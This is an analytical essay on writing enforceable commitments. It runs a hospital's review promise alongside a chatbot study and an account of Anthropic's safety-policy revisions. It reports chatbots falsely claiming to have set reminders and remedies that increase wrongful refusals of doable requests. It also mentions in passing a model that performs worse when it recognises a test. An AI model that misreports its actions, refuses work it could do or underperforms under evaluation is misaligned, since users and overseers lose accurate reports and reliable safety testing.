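A well-written promise may still be impossible to keep. If the hospital had no doctor on its night rota and no means of getting one, its promise of a review by five in the morning would be false comfort. Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if nothing available to the committer could carry out the action within the window once the trigger occurs. Anyone who knows the committer's resources can therefore detect an empty commitment without waiting for a breach.

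Tang and colleagues study chatbots. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a temporal failure if the chatbot runs only when a user writes to it, because it won't be running when the reminder is due. "I'll email you the summary" is a capability failure if it has no email tool. "A colleague will call you back" is an agentive failure if it has no way of asking a colleague. They also count two related faults. In a false claim, the chatbot reports that it has set a reminder when it hasn't. In an unanchored promise, it promises a reminder and has a tool to set one, but doesn't call the tool.

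The study tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) on 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Each model was tested in five setups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three with the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to send tickets to human staff. In half the conditions, the prompt stated what the model could do between messages. The models played either a general assistant or a utility company's support agent, and produced 23,440 responses in total. A detector identified promises without information about the setup, fixed rules determined whether the model could keep them, and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the rest of each reply.

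With no tools and no statement of its limits, the general assistant failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. Empty commitments accounted for 37.2 percentage points and false claims for 8.7. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5 per cent, and Ministral 3 the highest, at 59.7. The average fell to 32.8 per cent with basic tools, 28.8 with a memory, 23.7 with tickets and 14.8 with a scheduler. Each tool removed only the kind of failure it addressed. Even with a scheduler, the models failed to anchor 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed a tool call.

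The support agent failed less often, in 30.6 per cent of responses without tools, but it made many more promises on other people's behalf. These agentive failures made up 27.3 per cent of its commitments, against 1.3 per cent for the general assistant. A program that speaks for an organisation apparently tends to promise what colleagues will do, as the director did.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model the facts about its setup, gave it a "capability card" with instructions on when to promise and when to call a tool, or ran their checker on each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the general assistant. In a wrongful refusal, the model declines something it could have done.

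| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrongful refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but only by withdrawing promises. It never added the missing call to the scheduler, so the user got an honest answer but no reminder.

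GPT-6.1 Sol, tested separately, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses without tools and made no false claims in 5,860 responses. It mostly said that it could not do what the user wanted. It also judged its own responses, so this figure deserves some caution.

The 45.9 per cent is probably too high as well. When checked against 400 human labels, the checker caught 92 per cent of failures, but only 69 per cent of the replies it flagged were failures. Allowing for every false alarm, Tang and colleagues estimate that the rate is at least 31.5 per cent. They wrote over half of the requests themselves, and these led to more failures than requests from real sources. They estimate that real chats from 2023 and 2024 contained only about 0.4 empty commitments per thousand replies, because few users then asked for anything to happen later. The tests used single exchanges in English with simulated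 tools, and a call to the right tool counted as a success even if the model set a reminder for the wrong day.

Organisations can use the test even if the rates don't apply to them. On the day she made the promise, the director could have checked the rota and the vendor's contract. The rota gave a doctor time for three reviews a night, so the promise was not empty. A promise to also review the cases of patients who gave up waiting would have been empty, because the contract did not oblige the vendor to report them.

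The fallback in an if-then commitment gives a developer a way to keep its word even if it can't build the promised safeguard. The Carnegie primer says that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably is an unsolved problem, so a developer that promised only reliable refusals might be promising the impossible. If it also promises to hold the model back when it can't achieve them, it can always do that, at least until it has released the weights to the public.

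Feasibility in this sense is a weak requirement, because it takes only one possible way to succeed. A committer who can make success likely but not certain can promise a probability of success instead. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) uses commitments of this kind for planning programs.

### Precision and vagueness

The director was precise about the trigger and the time limit but vague about the review, and both the precision and the vagueness caused trouble. The redesigned software never met the trigger, and the night doctor worked to the deadline. If the director had promised "proper medical attention" instead, the commitment would have covered the father in the queue without an amendment, but the managers could also have counted a glance at a screen as proper attention.

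In his later paper on consent, Singh notes that no contract can specify every eventuality, and that "relational" contracts deal with this by letting the parties renegotiate as they go. This can work between the hospital and its vendor because they will still need each other next year. But a sick patient cannot renegotiate, so the hospital will interpret whatever the promise leaves vague.

The case for vagueness therefore depends on who interprets the promise. The hospital should be precise about facts that its own staff control and record, such as times and places. It can leave room for what nobody can foresee, such as the next redesign, if it states the purpose of the promise and lets someone else apply that purpose to new cases. People will still argue about the purpose, as they do in the eighth year, but the person hearing the argument will not be the one paying for the doctors.

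### The hospital's promise, rewritten

The table sets the director's wording beside one the hospital could have used.

| Part | The director's wording | A fuller specification |
|---|---|---|
| Committer | The hospital | The hospital, which also answers for agency doctors and the vendor's software |
| Beneficiary | Patients | Everyone who comes for care in the ten years; an elected patients' council can complain for them |
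| Purpose | Not stated | A person who has examined the patient decides whether the patient gets a bed |
| Trigger | A proposed refusal | The software proposes a refusal, or a patient has waited three hours without seeing a doctor |
| Action | "Review" | A doctor examines the patient in person and records a decision, with at least one finding the software did not supply |
| Time window | Four hours | Four hours from the recorded time of the proposal; for a patient in the queue, four hours from arrival |
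| Maintenance | Refuse nobody "on the output alone" | No refusal takes effect before that record exists; if the safeguard fails, the hospital restores it within a day |
| Evidence | Not stated | Times from a bedside terminal, open to an auditor whom the council chooses; the hospital must explain any missing record |
| Fallback | Not stated | If time runs out, the patient stays under a nurse's care until a doctor comes, and the review counts as late |
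| Feasibility | Not stated | Two doctors on every night rota; a vendor contract that requires reports on everyone who leaves without a bed |
| Escape clause | Not stated | For up to 24 hours after the ambulance service declares a major incident, a senior nurse may discharge patients; a doctor reviews each case the next day |
| Release | Not stated | Patients may give up their own review in writing; only the council can release the hospital from the rest |
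| Amendment clause | Not stated | The council must agree after a public hearing, and the hospital gives six months' notice |
| Disclosure | Not stated | Quarterly figures for proposals, refusals, late reviews and missing records |

The fallback keeps the patient in the hospital but does not promise a bed, because the hospital may be full. The escape clause covers a coach crash but not a winter flu season. Under these terms, the father in the queue would have been entitled to see a doctor by his fourth hour of waiting, and the doctor who cleared her cases from a screen would have broken the commitment three times in one night.

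## Committing when the future is uncertain

The rewritten promise still requires a doctor to examine each patient within four hours, and the hospital will sometimes fail to meet it because doctors fall ill and emergencies overlap. The director can estimate fairly well how often that will happen. She is much less sure how likely a new version of the software is to be dangerous, and she cannot estimate the probability of a redesign that nobody has imagined. A promise can allow for all three, but in different ways.

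### Promising the odds

Suppose that seven nights in ten at a hospital are normal, and on those nights a patient has a 99 per cent chance of a timely review. On the other three nights the hospital is short-staffed and the chance is 80 per cent. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.933, so the hospital could honestly tell patients that they have a 93 per cent chance.

Stated this way, the figure is only a forecast, and a hospital that later cut its rota could issue a lower one. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, show how to turn the forecast into a commitment. (This is Satinder Singh, who is unrelated to the Singh who devised the notation C(x, y, G, p).) They start from the fact that an agent controls its actions but not their outcomes, so it can promise to follow a plan that, given its beliefs when it makes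 the promise, has at least the stated chance of producing the result.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, compare this with a surgeon's commitment to a patient. The operation may fail, or the surgeon may find a more urgent problem and treat that instead, and still have deserved the patient's trust. They write a probabilistic commitment as ⟨Φ, T, ρ⟩, where Φ is the set of situations that count as success, T is the deadline and ρ is the promised probability. The committer may follow any plan π for which

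Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | π) ≥ ρ.

Here S_T is the situation at the deadline, and the probability averages over everything the committer thought possible at the start. For the hospital, Φ contains the situations in which a doctor has examined the patient, T is four hours and ρ is 0.93. The hospital can rearrange the rota or hire agency staff as long as its plan still meets the condition.

The hospital could instead list the conditions under which it will succeed, such as no flu among the doctors. But Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) point out in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* that such a list takes a lot of work to write. The beneficiary also usually can't observe the conditions or predict how likely they are. A single probability summarises them. A penalty for backing out would discourage frivolous withdrawals, but a patient would then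 know only that the hospital will compensate her, not how likely she is to need that compensation.

Promising a result sooner can mean promising it with a lower probability. Durfee and Singh imagine a program that can promise an analysis in two minutes with probability 0.95, or in one minute with probability 0.5. Given the faster promise, the user would start doing the analysis herself as a backup, so that promise is worth less to her. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, prove that for a fixed deadline, each further increase in the probability reduces the committer's expected value by at least as much as the one before. They suggest that the committer offer a short menu of promises, since only the committer knows which are feasible, and let the beneficiary choose. However, their agents share a goal, while a hospital and its patients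 share goals only in part.

### A missed review on a short-staffed night

One Friday a doctor phones in sick, everyone at the hospital knows the night will be short-staffed, and a man waits five hours for his review. Has the hospital broken its promise of 93 per cent?

Durfee and Singh's account implies that the hospital has not broken its commitment if it followed its plan. The plan always allowed for nights like this one, when it gave patients an 80 per cent chance, and the man was among the other 20 per cent. It would also be unreasonable to require the hospital to restore his chance to 93 per cent after the doctor had phoned in. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent promises to reach a certain place with probability 0.8, then by chance ends up in a position from which no plan offers that probability. If committers had to restore the original odds from every position,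 they could hardly ever make such promises.

The hospital still can't do as it likes on short-staffed nights. Suppose it had promised only 90 per cent but kept the same plan, which would give it some slack. On a short-staffed night, a manager could calculate that if normal nights reach 99 per cent, the hospital needs only 69 per cent tonight to average 90, and send a doctor home. On a normal night, another manager could calculate that if short-staffed nights reach 80 per cent, the hospital needs only 94.3 per cent. Each is right if the other nights go as planned. But if both managers act on their calculations, the average is 0.7 × 0.943 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.867, or 86.7 per cent, which breaks the hospital's promise.

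Zhang and colleagues found a loophole in an earlier version of their theory that a dishonest committer could have exploited in some cases. Their 2020 article on trustworthy commitments closes it with a stricter rule. If a committer changes its plan partway, the new plan must give at least as good a chance of meeting the commitment, from the situation reached, as the old plan did. On a short-staffed night, the hospital therefore owes each patient an 80 per cent chance, whatever it does on other nights.

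The man may feel that this doesn't address his complaint. He read 93 per cent on the notice and came in on a night when the staff knew the figure was 80. The hospital kept its promise to patients as a group, but it withheld a figure he could have used. It could easily fix this by publishing both figures and posting at the door which one applies that night.

### What the committer may do when it learns more

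According to Durfee and Singh, if the hospital discovers that reviews cost more than it thought, it can always carry on with its original plan, because a plan's cost doesn't affect its chance of success. It may switch to a cheaper plan only if that plan keeps the promised chance of success.

It is harder to deal with a plan that turns out to work less well than expected. Suppose half of all nights are short-staffed. The probability that a review is on time is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895, so with 1,040 proposed refusals a year, about 109 reviews will be late instead of 70. In 2015 Durfee and Singh left this as an open problem. They thought a faithful agent might have to abandon its original set of plans, but warned that unlimited freedom to do so would make the commitment meaningless. In the 2020 article's approach, the committer assigns a probability in advance to each way the world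 might be and averages over them. A hospital that had thought a bad staffing year quite possible would therefore have promised a little less.

This solution depends heavily on the hospital's beliefs. An optimistic hospital could promise a high figure, deliver a lower one and claim it had acted in good faith. Patients are better protected if the hospital publishes the assumptions behind its figure, so anyone can compare them with the rota.

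Sometimes the committer can't assign probabilities to the environments it might face. In their 2017 paper on regret, Zhang and colleagues have the committer list those environments and meet at least the promised odds in each one. If the hospital won't guess how common short-staffed nights are, it can promise only 80 per cent.

Several plans may meet that promise, and the committer chooses among them by regret. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best promise-keeping plan for the environment that turns up. Suppose three rotas all give every patient at least an 80 per cent chance of a timely review:

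| Rota | Cost in a mild winter | Cost in a flu winter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few doctors, with agency staff as needed | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Full rota all winter | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Few doctors, with two on standby | 20 | 45 | 10 |

The cheapest rota for a mild winter costs 10, and the cheapest for a flu winter costs 40. The standby rota is cheapest in neither, but it never costs more than 10 above the cheapest, so it has the smallest maximum regret. Zhang and colleagues show that the plan with the smallest maximum regret may not be the best plan for any environment, so a planner who considers only those best plans may miss it. It matters to patients that the planner compares regret only among plans that keep the promise, because savings in a mild winter then can't justify a breach in a flu winter.

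### Keeping something as it is

The four-hour review is an achievement commitment, which is a promise to bring something about. A maintenance commitment is a promise to keep something true. When researchers applied the same methods to maintenance commitments, their agents coordinated much less well. In *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) argue that the difficulty falls on the beneficiary, not on the committer as the researchers had assumed.

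A careful beneficiary can assume that a promised achievement will come at the last permitted moment, so that any surprise is in its favor. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a walker has 15 steps and starts at position 5 of a corridor that runs from 0 to 14. It earns a point for each step it spends at either end, but a closed gate blocks the way to 0. The committer promises to open the gate by step 9. The careful walker heads for the far end, arrives at step 9 and earns 6 points. The gate opens at step 4, and a walker who knew this in advance would have earned 10. But the careful walker does no worse than if the gate had stayed shut, and they prove that this holds for achievement commitments generally, given some simplifying assumptions.

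Suppose the gate is open and the committer promises to keep it open until step 7, but with probability zero, so the promise guarantees nothing. The matching cautious assumption is that the gate will close at once, so the walker sets off for the far end. After one step it sees that the gate is still open, assumes it will stay open until step 7, and turns back. The gate shuts at step 6, just as the walker reaches it. The far end is 13 steps away and the walker has 9 left, so it earns nothing. It would have earned 6 if it had ignored the gate. Failure does the most damage just before the beneficiary needs what was promised, and assuming an early failure doesn't guard against that.

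The town that closed its emergency ward because of the hospital's rule is in the same position. If the hospital had promised to start reviews by March, the town could have kept its ward open until then and lost little. With a promise to continue reviews for ten years, the town has no such safe option, because it would be worse off if the reviews stopped in the second year, after it had dismissed its doctors, than if they stopped on the first day.

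More detailed promises help the beneficiary. Zhang and colleagues found that when the committer also stated the odds at two earlier points, the beneficiary's losses could fall greatly for maintenance commitments, and much less for achievement commitments. Their experiments used two agents in tiny simulated worlds, but the finding probably applies more widely. The hospital could state how likely the reviews are to continue in each year, though this would leave it less free to change its plans in between.

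### Triggers that misfire

The hospital knows when its trigger has occurred, because the software records each proposal. In an AI developer's if-then commitment, the trigger is usually a dangerous ability that the developer can detect only by testing, and the tests are sometimes wrong.

Suppose 20 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones. The other 76 pass, including 4 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has about a 5 per cent chance (4/76) of being dangerous. Of the 24 flagged models, one in three is safe.

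By releasing those four dangerous models, the developer unknowingly breaks a promise to apply safeguards to every dangerous model, but keeps a promise to apply them to every flagged model. An outsider can check only the promise about flagged models, so that wording is usually better, but readers will misunderstand it unless the developer also publishes the 5 per cent.

A safety margin lowers the score at which the test flags a model. With invented but plausible figures, the effect might be:

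| Flagging rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 5.3% |
| Margin | 19 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.8% |
| Wide margin | 19.8 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 0.6% |

The margin catches three more dangerous models and holds back 16 more safe ones. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Widening it further catches 0.8 more dangerous models and holds back 24 more safe ones, a ratio of 30 to 1. If the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands, even the wider margin is probably worth having. But a developer that has to hold back six safe models in ten will want to narrow the margin, so it should fix the margin in the promise before it knows which models will be held back.

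A second test can work better than a margin. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would catch 96 per cent of dangerous models and flag 19 per cent of safe ones. Only 1.2 per cent of the models that passed both would be dangerous, and the developer would hold back about 15 safe models instead of 24. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both tests miss a model for the same reason, for instance because it performs worse whenever it recognises a test, the second test adds almost nothing.

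The 5 per cent also depends on what share of models are dangerous. If that share rises to half, the original test passes 10 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so a model that passes has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous. The developer can still keep its promise, but a pass is then much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A promise meant to last for several generations of models should therefore state the highest chance of danger the developer will accept in a model that passes, and require the developer to re-estimate the error rates and the share of dangerous models for each generation. These estimates will be rough, because developers have few known dangerous models on which to try the test.

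### Evidence before an irreversible step

A developer that is unsure about a model can test it for longer, but this helps only if the testing is safe and the results come in time. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt*, Saligrama (2026) works out when automatic controllers can learn enough in this way. Saligrama uses "commitment" differently, to mean the first action after which no safe course remains if the feared possibility is true. The evidence has to come before that action, because anything the action reveals comes too late.

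In the simplest example, a controller runs a machine that may be healthy or worn, and earns more by running it harder. On a worn machine, each command of strength u uses up θu² of a limited thermal margin d₀, where θ measures the wear. After each command, the controller gets a reading of θu plus random noise with variance σ². If it wants to stay within what a worn machine could stand, the sum of all its u² cannot exceed d₀/θ. The information in the readings also grows with u², so before it takes the risk, the controller can never collect more than

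θd₀/(2σ²),

however long it waits. Gentle commands use less of the margin, but they are less informative in the same proportion.

Suppose θ = 1, d₀ = 4 and σ = 1, so the system can collect at most 2 units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms, and suppose it may run only a 1-in-10,000 risk of damaging a worn machine. It would need roughly ln 10,000, or 9.2 units, to be nearly sure of running healthy machines at full power. With only 2, Saligrama's bound implies that it must keep at least 72 per cent of healthy machines within the worn machine's limits for the whole run.

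A controller can do much better when it can repeat an experiment that is both safe and informative. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both, and the gap between the controller's average loss and that of a fully informed controller shrinks towards zero.

This preprint is about control systems and applies to promises only by analogy, but the analogy helps identify steps that nobody can undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so anything it learns from public use comes too late for it to withdraw the model. If it first offers the model to a few customers on its own servers, it can still withdraw it. The hospital would take an irreversible step if it dismissed its night doctors because the software seemed reliable. It could first run the software for a year at no risk to patients, showing doctors its proposals only after they had made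 their own decisions. A promise can name the steps that are hard to reverse and the evidence the committer must have before taking each one.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Nobody had listed the third-year redesign as a possibility. A promise of 93 per cent would not have helped, because that figure depends on the software proposing refusals on both kinds of night.

Economists describe the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which specifies what everyone must do in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) relates this ideal to AI alignment, where it is difficult to give a system an objective that accurately represents what people want. Nobody could write such a contract for the hospital. Even if nights differed in only 20 yes-or-no ways, the contract would need over a million entries, and it would still omit queues if nobody had thought of them.

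Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. They compare designing an AI system to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party relies on another whose aims may differ. The designer gives the system a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Like an employment contract, the formula can leave out things people care about.

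Incomplete employment contracts still work fairly well because people read them against a background of law, custom and professional habit. A nurse whose contract doesn't mention queues still knows not to leave a sick man waiting in one until he gives up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build AI that can use this kind of background to interpret an incomplete contract, as people do.

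Such an AI system might have avoided the queue, but the director's promise also had a gap, and the vendor filled it without having to ask anyone. AI companies' voluntary pledges have less law and custom behind them than an employment contract, so the companies probably need to specify more fully who decides the cases their pledges don't cover.

### Rules and standards

A drafter can also choose how much to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, for example by judging whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to apply one or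 figure out what it requires. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

Suppose the hospital and the patients' council need 60 hours to agree on a rule, and each case takes two hours longer to judge without one. After 30 cases, the rule has saved as much time as it took to agree on. The software proposes twenty refusals a week, so a rule on the timing of reviews would reach that point within two weeks. The vendor may redesign the software only three times in ten years, so a detailed rule about redesigns would save only six hours in that time and would not be worth the effort. The hospital could instead adopt a general standard for redesigns, such as "no new version may make it harder for a patient to get a doctor's decision."

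A standard also lets whoever applies it use knowledge that nobody had when the hospital made the promise. But someone other than the hospital's managers has to apply it, as with any vague wording. In law, a court does this.

### Plans that adapt

Water engineers build defences for a climate and a population that they can't predict. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for this and illustrate it with long-term water management in the Rhine delta. Planners take some actions now and prepare others for later. For each action, they work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objective, such as a certain rise in sea level. Those conditions may arrive decades earlier in one future than in another, but the planners don't have to know when. They monitor signposts, which are measurements of change in the world, and act when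 one reaches a set value. The method suits deep uncertainty because nobody has to agree on how likely each future is.

The hospital could write part of its promise in the same way:

| Signpost | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who leave without seeing a doctor | More than 3 per cent in a month | The hospital treats everyone in the queue as a proposed refusal |
| Spare night doctors | Only three left | The hospital starts hiring |
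| Reviews shorter than three minutes | More than one in ten in a month | A senior doctor repeats a sample of reviews at the bedside |
| Wrong refusals by the software and by doctors | The software does better in two independent studies | The council holds a hearing, and reviews continue meanwhile |

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If the hospital loses one night doctor a month and takes three months to hire another, it has to start hiring while it still has three more doctors than it needs.

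The number of patients who leave would have revealed the unforeseen redesign because it measures what happens to patients rather than how the software works. The number of proposed refusals would have fallen to zero, which would have looked like an improvement. The studies of wrong refusals lead only to a hearing because they can't determine the purpose of a review.

### Outcome, policy, procedure or purpose

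The hospital can promise a result, a plan for getting it, a way of making decisions, or loyalty to an aim. These promises work under different kinds of uncertainty and leave the hospital different amounts of freedom. In the table, "policy" means a plan for what to do in each situation, as it does for planners.

| What the hospital promises | Uncertainty it survives | What defeats it | Discretion it leaves |
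|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: nobody who needs a bed goes home without one | New technology and methods | Bad luck | Any means |
| Policy: a plan that gives patients a 93 per cent chance of review in four hours | Known odds, including bad luck | Wrong estimates, and situations outside the plan | Any plan that keeps the odds |
| Procedure: test each new version and hear from patients before using it | Deep uncertainty, and disagreement about standards | A bad decision that followed every step | Any decision the steps allow |
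| Purpose: a person who has examined the patient decides | Unforeseen cases | Disagreement about what the purpose requires | Very wide, unless an outsider interprets it |

Suppose the father who waited in the queue did need a bed. Then the hospital broke an outcome promise to him. It may have kept a policy promise, because the software never proposed a refusal, so no review was required. A procedural promise would have required the hospital to hear from patients before switching to the new version. Someone might then have asked about the queue, but the hospital could still have switched without acting on what it heard. It clearly broke a promise of purpose, since nobody examined him.

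If a doctor examines a woman carefully within the hour but misses a rare condition and sends her home, the hospital has broken only its promise about outcomes, so it should not rely on outcomes alone. For a ten-year promise, the hospital could adopt a policy for ordinary nights and a procedure for new software, and have the council decide anything else according to the promise's purpose.

### Whether an adaptive promise can justify anything

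A hospital that is allowed to adapt its promise to new circumstances can try to present any inconvenience as one. In an extreme example from Durfee and Singh, an agent commits to a goal on condition that no better goal comes along. This commitment is worthless because the agent will do whatever it would have done anyway.

However, the hospital can let its actions change while keeping the rule for changing them fixed. It can set the signpost, the way of measuring it, the trigger and the response before the figures come in. Two outsiders looking at the same month's records should then agree on what the hospital had to do. If 4 per cent of patients left without seeing a doctor in June and the hospital did nothing in July, it broke its promise, however good its reasons. An adaptive promise is therefore stricter than a fixed one in some ways, because the hospital can also break it by failing to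 adapt. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues require a new plan to keep the old plan's odds, which anyone who has both plans can check.

This answer does not cover every case. The hospital may control the signpost, for instance if its receptionists record patients who gave up as "discharged". Also, a rule written in the first year cannot specify the response to something nobody had thought of.

The hospital can limit the damage by letting responses that give patients more protection take effect automatically and requiring any that give them less to go through the amendment clause.

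## Revising a commitment and breaking it

The hospital keeps its promise if it changes the reviews by the agreed route, with the consent of the patients' council. But suppose the director's original notice had ended with "we may update this policy", and her successor later put up a new notice that left out the reviews. The successor would be using a right that the hospital had claimed from the start, yet the neighbouring town that closed its emergency ward because of the reviews would have good reason to feel cheated.

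All twelve developers that METR compared reserve the right to change their safety frameworks. The best-documented dispute over such a change concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The company called this a revision, but many critics called it a broken promise.

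### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic divided dangerous abilities into levels and listed the safeguards each would require, calling these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards, it wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, quoted that sentence to a sceptic online, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

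Anthropic also said that it could revise the policy, as even its critics acknowledge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund list regular updates among the company's original commitments. They also describe a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, the 2023 text set a stricter standard for changing the commitments than the company later applied.

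### The smaller revisions

Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024 and admitted four shortfalls under the first version in its published changelog. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late. In response, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. The first version had also called for a sixfold safety margin, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and it conceded that its methods could not predict margins with confidence.

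The hospital would be doing something similar if it changed the limit to eight hours because one review came ten minutes late. That might be sensible if hurried doctors made mistakes, but patients would want to see the evidence.

Anthropic also widened the exception in version 2. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

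Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed a requirement that the company had to meet later that month, when it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

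### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the first threshold for automating AI research, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy that set the threshold.

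Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, such as filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much more for the industry. For example, once AI can compress two years of earlier progress into one, every developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic previously presented some of these standards as its own commitments, according to Williams and Freund, but now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

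The company will now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report will assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. The company will also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower these goals merely because it cannot meet them. It has kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

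Anthropic had promised an outcome, that the risk from its own models would be acceptable. It now mostly promises to follow procedures and disclose information. The new promises are easier to check, but the company could keep all of them and still release a model after reporting that the risk was unacceptably high.

A stricter standard applies in two situations. Anthropic says it will follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic will also hold itself to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. The table shows what each version required when Anthropic reached a threshold without the safeguards, and draws on these accounts and those of Mowshowitz and of Williams and Freund.

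| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep to the same strict standard | Pause | Pause | Keep to the strict standard |
| Anthropic has a substantial lead | Pause | Pause | Keep to the original commitments |
| Anthropic is slightly ahead, and no rival is about to cross | Pause | Pause | May go ahead |
| A rival has crossed without safeguards, or is about to | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | May go ahead |

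By version 2, Anthropic had already freed itself from having to follow a stricter standard than a reckless rival. A 2026 change also allows it to cross a threshold first when it is narrowly ahead. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so narrow leads are probably common and the condition about a substantial lead may seldom apply.

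Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic would be assessing its own work. Version 3.3 introduced a new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

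### The defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier written the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks a company facing a new kind of risk knows too little to choose binding commitments well and may regret them. Anthropic did choose some badly, such as the sixfold margin it could not measure. Drake Thomas, another employee, adds that no version made clear what "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected the company to amend. Karnofsky does not seem to have oversold the policy. Thomas says Karnofsky has been consistent from the beginning, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the policy's harshest critics, says essentially the same.

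Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy, puts more weight on what rivals do. He told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had come. If Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, he said, it would have no real credibility to talk about risks and would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

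This argument is strongest when one company's model can replace another's. A terrorist needs only one chatbot, so if a rival already offers a model that gives the same help, withdrawing Claude protects almost nobody. But the rival can say the same about Claude. Each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no danger, even though the models together create all of it. Anthropic accepts this and calls it a collective action problem. Williams and Freund reply that a company which believes this should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was then doing.

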